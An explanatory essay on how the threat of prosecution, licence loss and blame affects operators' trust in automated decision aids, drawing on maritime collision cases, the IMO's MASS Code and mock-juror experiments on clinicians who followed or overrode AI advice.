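# How sanctions and accountability affect operators' trust in automated decisions

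## Trust, reliance and accountability: the basic concepts

People who run ships, trains, aircraft and clinics increasingly work with decision aids, systems that give them an alarm, a prediction or a recommended action. The operator, the person using such a system, can usually accept, check or reject its output, and may face punishment if things go badly. Two fields study how the prospect of punishment affects that choice. Human-factors research looks at how people work with machines, and social psychology looks at how people decide when they must explain themselves to others. The two fields use some of the same terms in different senses, and a case from a ship's bridge can introduce most of these terms.

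A merchant ship is under way at night. The officer of the watch, who is currently in charge of navigation, is on the bridge, and the master (the captain, who holds overall legal responsibility for the ship) is asleep. Another ship is crossing ahead, and the collision-avoidance aid recommends a turn to starboard. The officer has doubts because a faint radar echo, perhaps a fishing boat, has come and gone on that side, and the aid does not seem to have allowed for it. Someone will ask why the officer turned towards an echo they had seen if they follow the recommendation and hit the fishing boat, or why they rejected the advice if they try something else and hit the ship ahead.

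Researchers are already studying aids of this kind. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, showed seafarers pictures of close encounters, along with a simulated assistant's decision and how much weight it had given to rudder and speed. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) examines explanations drawn on the ship's electronic chart, meant to help a human supervisor understand why the system chose a manoeuvre. An officer's decision and an aid's can differ even when neither is faulty. For example, the collision regulations require ships to pass at a "safe distance", but *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that the term has no standard quantitative definition.

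### Trust and reliance

Trust is the operator's belief that the system will perform well in the current situation. Reliance is acting on the system's output or leaving the system in control, whether or not the operator trusts it. An operator overrides the system by rejecting its output or taking back control.

The separation owes much to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The paper places trust in a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Strictly, then, trust is an evaluation based on beliefs, but for a question about penalties this matters less than the gap between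 an operator's state of mind and their behaviour. Workload, lack of time and the operator's confidence in their own skill can all affect whether trust leads to reliance. An officer may trust the aid and still not use it because setting it up takes longer than making the turn by hand.

*Trust Us*, a paper that tries to reconcile the two most cited definitions of trust, adds a step in which a person weighs trust, as an attitude, against perceived risk to form an intention to rely. The threat of losing a licence can be part of that perceived risk, so it may change what the officer does without changing the officer's opinion of the aid.

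An operator may follow a system without trusting it. Company procedures may require officers to take the recommended turn unless they have a clear reason not to, and a faint echo may not seem reason enough. Or the officer may expect an inquiry to forgive a turn more readily if the system recommended it. An officer may also override a system they think is nearly always right, because the master's standing orders call for a wider berth or because they expect to take all the blame on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

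This complicates measurement. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) separates the attitude of trust from the behaviour that expresses it. Questionnaires and, less commonly, physiological measures are used to assess the attitude, while records of what people do are used to assess the behaviour. A count of overrides is therefore weak evidence of distrust on its own, particularly where operators had reason to fear the consequences of their decisions. A high score on a trust questionnaire is equally weak evidence of how an officer will act when the master is asleep and there are two minutes to decide.

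Safety requires calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They use the term resolution for how finely trust tracks capability. An officer who has the same moderate confidence in the aid in every sea and every kind of traffic has trust of low resolution. One who trusts it to track large ships but not to pick out small wooden boats has trust with high functional specificity. The officer in the example may have this second kind of trust, relying on the aid for the ship ahead but having a well-founded doubt about the echo.

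### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

The standard terms for bad reliance, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation too much. It doesn't require bad intent. An officer who relies on the aid in a crowded fishing ground when it was designed for open water is misusing it, even if nobody explained the limit. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Disuse is relying on automation too little. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. For example, an officer might silence an alarm that sounds for every buoy and still have it off when a ship approaches.

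Misuse and disuse describe conduct, whereas overtrust and distrust describe belief. People probably confuse them because they often occur together, but a penalty can produce one without the other. Suppose the officer thinks the recommended turn is wrong but makes it anyway because it will be easier to defend. If the turn is wrong, the officer has misused the aid without overtrusting it. Lectures on the aid's limits would not help, since the officer already knows them.

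Automation bias is using a system's output instead of checking for oneself. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes it as a tendency to disregard contrary information, or not to look for it, once a computer has produced an answer that the person accepts as correct. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, define it as thoughtless acceptance of a system's decisions or recommendations. It leads to errors of omission and commission. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the aid raises no alarm for a small boat that reflects radar poorly, and the officer does not look out of the window, where the boat's light is visible. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong output although other evidence contradicts it. For example, the officer turns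 to starboard because the aid recommends it, although the boat's light is in plain view on that side.

An observer cannot tell from a commission error whether the officer never weighed the light against the recommendation or weighed it and chose the safer course for their career. The definition that Kupfer and colleagues use covers only thoughtless acceptance. The distinction matters for remedies, because a threat of punishment might make an inattentive officer more attentive but make a calculating one more inclined to protect their career.

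### Responsibility, accountability and sanction

Responsibility is the duty to get a task right, and the rules for a ship's bridge are unusually explicit about who holds it. The international code on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, which AMSA's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013) reproduces for Australian crews, makes the officer of the watch "primarily responsible at all times" for safe navigation. The officer keeps this duty even when the master is on the bridge, until the master specifically takes it over and both understand that this has happened. The code has no similar procedure for handing the duty to a machine. It requires the officer to know the capabilities and limitations of every electronic aid on board, and to call the master at once if in any doubt. Under Rule 7 of the collision regulations, in NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), crews must also treat doubt about a risk of collision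 as a risk, and must not make assumptions from "scanty radar information". Rule 2 does not excuse the owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglecting the rules or the ordinary precautions of seamen, and it makes no exception for advice that came from a computer.

Operators can feel less responsible for a decision than they legally are. Cummings argues that a decision aid may act as a "moral buffer", a psychological distance between people and the effects of their actions, so that operators come to feel the machine is in charge. She is mainly concerned with weapons and medical systems. A merchant ship's officer who felt this way would still have the same legal duties, so the feeling would be dangerous for the officer as well as for everyone else.

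Accountability is having to answer for what one did. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, treat it as a question with several parts: who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for meeting or missing the standard. The officer might have to answer to the master, the company, the authority that issued the licence, or a court. A sanction is a penalty that may follow, so it concerns only the last part of the question. The sanction regime is the full set of criminal, civil, licensing and employer-imposed penalties an operator faces after harm or error.

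Responsibility, accountability and sanctions can occur separately. An officer who keeps a careless watch and misses the fishing boat by luck has failed in a responsibility but may never have to account for it. An officer whom the master questions the next morning is accountable for the turn, but may face nothing worse than an awkward conversation. A company that dismisses an officer without hearing an explanation has imposed a sanction with very little accountability. These differences limit what any one kind of evidence can show. Psychologists, for example, usually create accountability in the laboratory by telling participants that they will have to explain their decisions in an interview, which is very different from facing prosecution.

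### Answering for the process or for the outcome

What the officer must answer for matters as much as whether they are held accountable at all. Outcome accountability means answering for how a decision turned out, such as whether the ships collided, while process accountability means answering for how it was reached, such as whether the officer kept a proper lookout, plotted the echo and called the master. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes the pure form of each as giving almost no weight to the other's criterion, and adds that most real systems are hybrids whose weights shift with the task. The distinction comes from social psychology. Later work such as *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* cites a 1999 paper by Lerner and Tetlock for it, although experimenters were already comparing the two types in the early 1990s.

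The main objection to judging people by outcomes is that outcomes depend partly on luck. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with a simple model from economics. The value of someone's work is *y* = *a* + *e*, where *a* is effort, which the person controls, and *e* is noise, which they do not. Their pay is *w* = *s* + *by*, a fixed salary plus a share *b* of the result. Under pure process accountability, *b* is zero. As *b* grows, noise has more effect on the worker's pay. The same arithmetic applies to penalties. For example, two ship's officers may make identical checks and turns, but only one loses a licence, because the fishing boat that officer meets swerves at the last moment.

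Defenders of outcome accountability reply that following a process can become an empty routine. The watchkeeping code tells officers to test the automatic pilot by hand at least once a watch, and an officer can record the test regularly without learning much from it. Judging by results also leaves people free to find better methods than the approved ones. Patil and colleagues raise a related worry that people in organisations with firm views on correct procedure may do whatever looks acceptable to those who will judge them. If the approved procedure on a ship is to follow the aid, process accountability will push an officer who doubts the aid towards following it.

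Organisations also differ in how they respond to the errors they find. A blame culture is an organisation or industry that responds to error mainly by finding an individual and punishing them. Its investigators would tend to end their inquiry into the fishing-boat collision once they had identified the officer who ordered the turn, and might never examine why the aid ignored the echo. A just culture is a policy of not punishing honest error while still punishing gross negligence and deliberate violations. Under such a policy, an officer who had left the bridge to sleep would be punished, but one who had misjudged a faint echo would not.

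### Three routes from penalty to conduct

A penalty could work by changing how carefully the operator checks. An officer who expects hard questions may study the radar longer, go out to look for a light, or wake the master. Better checking helps the officer tell good advice from bad, so the officer may be less likely either to follow a bad recommendation or to reject a good one.

Accountability could also change which error is safer for the operator. Tetlock and Mellers explain this with signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions based on ambiguous evidence. They imagine three equally skilled forecasters judging whether a country is building nuclear weapons. The forecasters make different mistakes only because one raises the alarm on slight evidence, one requires a great deal, and one falls in between. Unless accountability improves how people process information, Tetlock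 and Mellers write, "all it can do is change the relative mix of errors". On the bridge, the mix depends on how much contrary evidence the officer wants before overriding the aid. If inquiries are hardest on officers who rejected advice, officers want more evidence before overriding, so they follow more advice, both good and bad. They want less if inquiries are hardest on those who followed bad advice. Either shift can happen without a change in anyone's trust in the aid.

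Finally, sanctions can affect what operators learn about the system's faults. Trust depends on information, much of it from other people; Lee and See include reputation and gossip among the influences in their model. Suppose the officer notices the fishing boat late, swerves, and misses it. If the officer reported the incident, the company and other crews would learn that the aid can overlook small boats, but the report would also record the officer's own slow reaction. If fear of punishment keeps the officer quiet, colleagues go on trusting the aid in the conditions where it fails. Here the penalty does affect trust, among people who were never at risk of punishment over that incident.

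These routes can have opposite effects. If a company dismisses an officer who took the aid's advice and struck a fishing boat, others in the fleet may watch the radar more closely, which is a gain. But they may also begin to override sound recommendations, because a colleague lost their job after following the aid's advice, and they may stop reporting near misses. The extra care could show on the next voyage, while the missing reports might not cause harm until years later, on a ship whose crew had never heard of the dismissal.

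## Who is punished when a ship comes to harm

Suppose the officer of the watch follows the aid's advice, turns to starboard and sinks the fishing boat, drowning two of its crew. Within hours, safety investigators will start asking why the collision happened, and prosecutors will look at whether anyone committed a crime. The licensing authority will consider whether the officer is fit to serve, the employer whether to keep them on, and the insurers will look at who has to pay. The inquiries overlap, and evidence from one can appear in another.

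### From casualty to penalty

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, requires a safety investigation whenever an accident kills someone or destroys a ship. The flag state, the country whose flag the ship flies, is responsible for the investigation, although the state whose waters the ship was in may take part or lead. Investigators look for causes to prevent similar accidents. Sweden's accident investigation authority states in its reports that it does not assign blame under criminal, civil or administrative law (SHK, 2021). IMO rules also entitle seafarers to legal advice, before they give evidence, about the risk of incriminating themselves.

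The police run a separate inquiry. In coastal waters, the coastal state normally handles it. After a collision on the high seas, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows only the flag state or the accused seafarer's own country to prosecute, so a trial may take place far from the collision. In *Ship’s master and operator sentenced over fatal crash at sea* (2025), the British government reported that a court in Southampton had sentenced the master of the UK-registered *Scot Carrier*, and the company that managed the ship, over a collision off southern Sweden that killed two sailors on a Danish vessel.

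A foreign seafarer may have to wait in custody for trial. In July 2026 the Norwegian cargo ship *Misje Verde* ran down a family's motorboat near Gothenburg, with a Russian master and a Swedish pilot on the bridge. (Pilots are navigators with local knowledge who join a ship for the difficult part of its passage.) Prosecutors held the master because he might flee or interfere with the investigation, according to The Maritime Executive's *Pilot Charged in Incident Where Cargo Ship Ran Over Pleasure Boat*. gCaptain reported that prosecutors found no legal grounds for holding the pilot.

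National law and the kind of evidence determine what safety investigators may pass to the police. Interviews tend to have the most protection. In Britain, a court can order the release of a statement that a witness gave to safety investigators only if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Prosecutors can obtain recordings more easily. The most important is usually from the voyage data recorder, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box, which stores radar images and speech on the bridge. Swedish prosecutors had early access to the *Misje Verde*'s recorder and to position tracks from both vessels, and they charged both men within about a month. *Swedish Prosecutors Charge Ship Master and Pilot Over Fatal Collision* (Schuler, 2026) quotes the senior prosecutor as saying that he now knew "for certain" what the radar screens could have shown.

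Casualty and criminal investigations can be less separate in the United States, where the Coast Guard conducts both. After a barge struck a sailing boat from a children's camp in Miami, the Coast Guard referred its casualty investigation to the Department of Justice for possible prosecution, according to Hoodline (2026), which relayed a local broadcaster's report.

Countries differ in how serious negligence must be before it is a crime. Swedish law punishes negligence in maritime traffic unless it is minor. In English law, manslaughter by negligence requires gross negligence. A London court convicted the master of the container ship *Solong* of this offence in February 2026 (Rahn, 2026, *Russian captain found guilty in North Sea tanker collision*). The American offence of seaman's manslaughter covers "misconduct, negligence or inattention" by anyone employed on a vessel, as the U.S. Department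 of Justice describes it, and carries up to ten years in prison. The federal appeals court that covers Texas held in *United States v. O'Keefe* (2005) that ordinary negligence is enough, so an honest lapse that would not be manslaughter in England could lead to a conviction in Texas.

An officer may also lose their certificate of competency, the licence to serve in a given rank. Under the international convention on seafarers' training, each country must have a procedure for investigating the holders of its certificates and, if necessary, suspending or cancelling them. The authority that issued the certificate makes that decision, and it may not be in the country that held the trial. An acquitted officer may still lose the certificate, because the authority judges fitness rather than guilt. The employer can act sooner than the court or the authority. Many seafarers sign on for one tour at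 a time, so a company that has lost confidence in an officer may not need to dismiss them, because it can decline to offer another contract.

Insurance and cargo law give the company a financial interest in how others explain the accident. Standard English hull policies cover damage caused by the negligence of the master, officers, crew or pilot, but this cover may not apply if the owners or managers failed to exercise due diligence. Under the Hague-Visby Rules, which govern many cargo contracts, a carrier can escape liability for cargo damage if the crew made an error of navigation, but not if the carrier failed to take proper care to make the ship seaworthy. If the company knew that its collision-avoidance aid missed small boats and sent the ship to sea without telling the crew, a finding that the officer misread the radar would cost it less than a finding that blamed the aid. This creates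 an incentive to favour one explanation over another, although it doesn't show that companies or insurers generally do so. The fishermen's families would normally have a claim against the owner in either case, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence.

### The duty of lookout and the machine's advice

Most charges after a collision rest on Rule 5 of the collision regulations, which requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times. Those on board must use sight, hearing and all other available means that suit the conditions to fully judge the situation and the risk of collision. Rule 13 requires a vessel overtaking another to keep clear of it.

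National law turns a breach of these rules into an offence, often through a looser standard such as "good seamanship". Tiberg and Widlund's *Gott sjömanskap* points out that this standard is central to both criminal and civil cases in Sweden but has no statutory definition. Its meaning comes from past judgments, so an officer can't look up how much checking of a machine's advice will be enough. A court will decide that afterwards, knowing the outcome.

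A decision aid is presumably one of the "available means" in Rule 5. The rule could therefore count against an officer who ignored the aid's warning, and also against one who followed its recommendation without looking for the fishing boat's light. In principle, the officer's safest course is to check before following or overriding the aid, which is also what a safety engineer would want. But an officer with two minutes to decide may not have time for a check that would satisfy a court.

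The master can be at fault while asleep, though for different conduct. Fault would depend on whether the master had left a competent officer in charge, posted a lookout, and given clear orders about when to call the master and how far to rely on the aid.

### The MASS Code

In May 2026, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), which applies to cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. IMO (2026) plans to learn from a trial phase, adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

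Under the Code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), as set out in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), "enhanced automation does not qualify a ship as a MASS". The Code applies only where autonomous or remote technology augments or replaces work the crew would otherwise do and the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. An aid that recommends a turn and leaves the officer to make it would probably not bring a ship under the Code, so the officer would remain under the ordinary rules.

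On a ship covered by the Code, a human master is responsible at all times, whatever the mode of operation. The master may work ashore in a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. Before taking over, the new master should have enough time and information to understand the ship's situation.

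Under the Code, crew and remote operators should also be able to "understand and interpret system outputs", to supervise the system and verify its decisions "as appropriate", and to intervene or override it "if required". Controls for overriding the navigation system should be simple, independent of the system and immediate in effect. The operators should have ample time and enough information to take control, and should always be prepared to do so.

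These provisions could help or hurt a master in court. A master whose system raised the alarm ten seconds before a collision could argue that the designers had not allowed the ample time the Code calls for, but one who had enough time and a working override would find it hard to blame the system. The qualifications "as appropriate" and "if required" leave open how much verification is enough, so a court would face much the same uncertainty as with good seamanship.

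The Code also gives duties to software developers and operating companies. Software should be auditable and traceable to the organisations behind it, and those organisations should have arrangements that ensure accountability for its performance. But the Code sets no penalties for anyone, and it doesn't reduce the master's responsibility when the software is at fault. National law still determines how to divide the blame.

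The Code's record-keeping provisions may affect operators more than any of this. Systems should log enough data to reconstruct the ship's operation completely, including automated decisions, and keep it for at least 30 days. Flag states and marine investigators can request this data. An inquiry could then compare each recommendation with what the operator did and check how long they took. The Code does not give prosecutors access to the logs, but prosecutors in Sweden have already built a case on data from a conventional ship's recorder.

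### The *Misje Verde* judgment

The collision happened at about 21:27 on 28 July 2026, in a busy fairway among islands. The *Misje Verde*, almost 90 metres long and travelling at about 12 knots, came up behind two leisure boats travelling at about 7. It struck one of them, a cabin motorboat carrying a couple and their two children. The mother and one child drowned.

*Pilot and master both convicted*, a summary of the 29-page judgment, describes how the two men on the bridge divided the work. Early in the passage, the pilot offered to take over the steering and the master accepted. The master then asked whether he could do some paperwork, and the pilot did not object. The master sat at a desk on the bridge for most of the voyage and did not look at the radar after leaving port. In court, he said that they shared the lookout and that the pilot was in charge of the radar, while the pilot said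 the lookout was entirely the master's job.

The ship had two radars, and the pilot used only one. Both boats appeared on it as dots for much of the last 15 minutes before the collision. About six minutes before the collision, he adjusted a filter that removes echoes from rain and waves, and the boats became harder to see and then disappeared. At about the same time, they showed clearly, with trails, on the second radar, which nobody was using. The pilot said he had checked the filter by confirming that he could still see a buoy and an anchored ship. This is a familiar problem with automation, because operators test a system on the targets they know about and have no easy way of noticing those it has removed.

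The Gothenburg District Court convicted the master and the pilot on 30 September of causing death and injury through negligence and of negligence in maritime traffic. It found that both had done something to keep a lookout, but neither had kept the constant and careful lookout the rules require. They had never agreed who was responsible for it. According to the presiding judge, Anne Rapp, quoted in William Eriksson's *Kaptenen och lotsen döms efter olyckan på Tjörn* (2026), the master had overall responsibility for the failure to make clear who was keeping the lookout. A pilot is normally an adviser, but this one had taken on more of the navigation than his assignment necessarily involved, so he too was responsible for the lookout.

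The pilot took on more responsibility as he took over work from the master, but the master remained as responsible as before. The master seemed to accept this in his evidence, as reported in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen på Misje Verde*. He blamed the pilot for the accident, but said that he himself was legally responsible for everything on board, whether he was asleep or not, and that he could not stand watch 24 hours a day.

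If an autonomous system had been steering instead of the pilot while the master did his paperwork, the court could not have convicted the system and would have criticized the master at least as strongly as it did. This comparison is mine, as no court has yet had to make it, and a court might treat reliance on an approved system more leniently than reliance on an unspoken arrangement with a colleague.

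The court gave the master and the pilot conditional sentences and also fined the pilot. Prosecutors had asked for prison, and the master had already spent time in detention. According to The Maritime Executive's *Swedish Court Finds Captain and Pilot Negligent in Summer Boating Accident*, the pilots' association objected to the precedent, and media reports said both men planned to appeal. Pilotage in the area stopped briefly, affecting about ten ships, after occupational health advisers recommended a pause to protect pilots' mental health.

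### The Houston indictment

In November 2026, a US federal indictment charged another pilot with seaman's manslaughter. He had been directing the bulk carrier *Yangze 7* in the Houston Ship Channel in July 2024 when it collided with the towing vessel *Miss Peggy*, which capsized and sank with five people on board. One of them, a 25-year-old deckhand, died. *Houston Ship Pilot Faces Historic Manslaughter Charge After Fatal Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that federal officials describe the case as the first of its kind against a ship pilot. The pilot, who is presumed innocent unless convicted, faces up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

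The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, had published its findings three months earlier. The pilot had spent 39 minutes on a personal phone call, which ended two minutes and 16 seconds before the collision. But the ship's bridge team did not notice the towing vessel until it was less than a ship's length ahead, and the towing vessel's captain did not notice the ship coming up behind. The pilots' organisation had no policy against such calls.

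The Gothenburg and Houston cases show what an operator may face after a failure of lookout, but not whether that prospect changes anyone's trust in automation. Neither prosecution concerned an officer who had followed or overridden a machine's recommendation, and nobody measured whether other pilots' or officers' trust in their equipment changed afterward.

### Fear of prosecution and the fair-treatment guidelines

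In 2013 Seafarers' Rights International, a legal research centre in London, published the best-known survey of seafarers' experience of criminal law. It collected 3,480 questionnaires from seafarers of 68 nationalities. About 8% of respondents had faced criminal charges, including nearly 24% of masters, and a third knew a colleague who had. Most of those charged said they had no lawyer and felt intimidated or threatened. Across the whole sample, 46% said they would be reluctant to cooperate fully with casualty investigators.

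Seafarers with a grievance may have been more likely to fill in the questionnaire, so the share who had faced charges may be higher among respondents than among seafarers in general. The answers are also well over a decade old and cover every kind of charge, including pollution and smuggling. They are better evidence that many seafarers expect unfair treatment than of how likely prosecution is after a collision. They also do not show how an officer would respond to an automated recommendation.

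IMO and the International Labour Organization (ILO) have tried to address the unfair treatment. Their 2006 guidelines cover seafarers whom a foreign state detains after a maritime accident. The guidelines call for access to a lawyer and an interpreter, protection against self-incrimination, and detention that lasts no longer than necessary. Guidelines from 2025 extend similar protections to seafarers detained abroad over alleged crimes. Neither set is binding, and neither changes what counts as a crime. They might make an officer less afraid of being detained abroad for months, but they don't protect against a conviction for negligence after a fair trial.

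### For and against prosecution

One argument for prosecution is that no other process settles fault in public. Safety investigators decline to apportion blame, and an employer or licensing authority may act without hearing from the victims. *Kaptenen och lotsen döms för olyckan* (Bornemann, 2026) reports that the bereaved family in the *Misje Verde* case welcomed the trial, though their lawyer said there was no joy in such a verdict. Supporters can also argue that the threat of conviction makes people keep a better lookout, and that a professional who kills someone through inattention should not be treated more leniently than a motorist who does the same.

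Companies can be prosecuted as well as individuals. In the *Scot Carrier* case, the court fined the management company £180,000 and gave the master a suspended sentence, according to gCaptain. The prospect of such fines gives a company a reason to fix its training and equipment.

Critics reply that criminal blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest the controls. An excavator on the *Misje Verde*'s foredeck and her low stern restricted the view ahead. The company's instructions forbade sailing that low at the stern with the excavator aboard, but according to the court neither man knew this. Hindsight is another problem, because the court examined saved radar images knowing which two dots mattered, whereas the pilot had a screen full of course lines, rain echoes and other information. The judges acknowledged that the recorder saved an image only every 15 seconds and so did not show exactly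 what the men had seen.

The most serious practical objection is that fear of prosecution may keep people from telling investigators what happened. The survey's 46% figure partly supports this.

A retired pilot, Martin Staf, considers the *Misje Verde* verdict reasonable. He told Kevin Eriksson (2026), in *Styr man fartyget måste man ha koll*, that whoever steers the ship has to make sure it doesn't hit anyone. He also said that pilots sometimes steer while the ship's officers attend to other things. A supporter of prosecution could take that as a sign that the practice needs deterring, though a critic could answer that the court punished two men for an arrangement their industry had long tolerated.

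## How people judge an operator who followed or overrode the machine

An officer who doubts a recommendation may wonder whether following or overriding it would look worse at an inquiry. The Gothenburg and Houston prosecutions don't settle this, and cases that depend on a machine's advice are still rare in other fields too. Researchers have therefore asked people, mostly members of the public, to read short accounts of an accident and judge the person involved. Several of the most useful experiments concern radiologists, who, like an officer at the radar, can examine the raw image as well as the machine's assessment and have to answer for the conclusion.

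### Missing what the machine found

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* with 1,334 American adults acting as mock jurors. Each read about a patient or family suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the five versions of each case. One version did not mention AI. In the others the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and half of these versions also gave an error rate for the AI. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. These are the shares who said no, and so sided with the patient:

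| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the bleed case, the share of people siding with the patient was 23 percentage points higher when the radiologist disagreed with a correct AI than when both made the same mistake, and 17 points higher than when there was no AI. Sharing the AI's mistake did little to protect the radiologist. Compared with having no AI, it lowered the share siding with the patient by six points in the bleed case and two in the other case, and neither difference was statistically significant.

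In the bleed case, when participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share of them who sided against the radiologist who had dismissed one fell from 73% to 49%, slightly below the figure with no AI. In the cancer case, it fell by less than six points. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* quotes Bernstein's explanation that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect" and feel more sympathy for the radiologist once they know otherwise.

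That explanation fits the false alarms better than the all-clears. An AI whose all-clears are wrong only 1% of the time is very good, yet hearing this helped the radiologist who had made the same mistake. Participants may have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a reliable system must have been hard to see. If so, they were using the error rate as evidence about the scan, as a careful juror should. Either way, the defence requires that somebody has measured the error rate, so an officer whose collision-avoidance aid has no published false-alarm rate for small boats could not use it.

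The same group's follow-up, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied when the radiologist saw the AI's result. In the case participants read, a patient arrived at hospital with signs of a stroke, and the doctors needed to rule out a bleed before giving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, the radiologist saw no bleed, and the drug left the patient with irreversible brain damage. Some participants read that the radiologist looked at the scan once, already knowing about the flag. Others read that the radiologist looked once without the AI and again after seeing its result. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after the single reading and 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. The second figure is close to the group's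 earlier result for a radiologist working without AI.

The mistake and the injury were identical in both versions, so participants were giving credit for the process. But the careful radiologist both looked twice and formed a first opinion independently of the machine, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. On a ship, an officer who plots an echo before consulting the aid has formed an independent opinion but may have looked only once.

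Baird thinks this pattern discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He adds that patients suffer as a result, through extra tests and worry. His experiments, however, tested only cases in which the radiologist missed an abnormality. No participants judged a radiologist who had accepted a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a harmful procedure. That case would be closer to an officer who makes a bad turn because the aid recommended it.

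### Accepting or rejecting advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how people judge a physician who accepts bad advice. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a physician choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the physician either accepted its recommendation or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher score means less risk of liability.

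*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new samples, including 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves, so other physicians' opinions carry more weight there than with an American jury.

| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians |
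|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | about 6.1 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

In 2020, Americans rated physicians 1.22 points higher if they followed the AI's advice, whichever dose they gave, and 0.68 points higher if they gave the standard dose, whatever the AI had advised. The two effects were additive, so a physician who rejected an unusual recommendation gained 0.68 points for giving the standard dose but lost 1.22 for going against the AI, a net loss of 0.54. Legal scholars had expected the opposite, because malpractice law has traditionally favoured standard care.

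By 2023 both effects had shrunk. The same subtraction gives 0.42 points for following the AI and 0.29 for the standard dose. The scores for accepting and rejecting unusual advice were now so close that the researchers treated them as equivalent. The pattern had survived, as Tacconelli and colleagues stress, but following the machine gave only about a third of the protection it had given three years earlier. Public experience of AI may have changed people's minds, or the two samples may have differed in some other way.

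The German physicians were more lenient than the American public overall. They also judged a colleague who had accepted unusual advice about as favourably as one who had accepted standard advice. This could matter at sea, where other mariners may advise a court or sit on a licensing inquiry. However, physicians at four university hospitals are weak evidence of how a panel of captains would judge.

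In these experiments, following the machine protects an operator best when it recommends what a competent colleague would have done anyway. An officer who turns towards a visible light because the aid said so is like the physician who gave the unusual dose on the AI's advice, since both followed the machine against ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that a clinician may be legally liable either way, for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding available information after rejecting a right one.

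The patient in these scenarios always came to harm, so any advice the physician accepted had turned out badly, and any advice the physician rejected had, by implication, been right. Participants who marked down the physician for rejecting advice therefore knew that the advice had been correct, as did Bernstein's participants when they judged the radiologist who dismissed the AI's alarm. Some of the penalty for overriding may be due to hindsight, and might have been just as large if a colleague had given the ignored advice.

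### Whether the machine takes a share of the blame

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) compared human and AI advice in an experiment with real money. Participants chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that urged one option or the other. A separate group of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each decision, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

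Participants spent an average of 5.41 points to punish someone who selfishly kept money from a charity without having received any advice. They spent 4.34 points if the person had followed selfish advice and 6.12 if the person had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from a human or a machine made no detectable difference. The medical experiments found roughly the same pattern for AI advice. However, keeping money from a charity is a deliberate act, so it is not comparable to an officer misjudging a turn.

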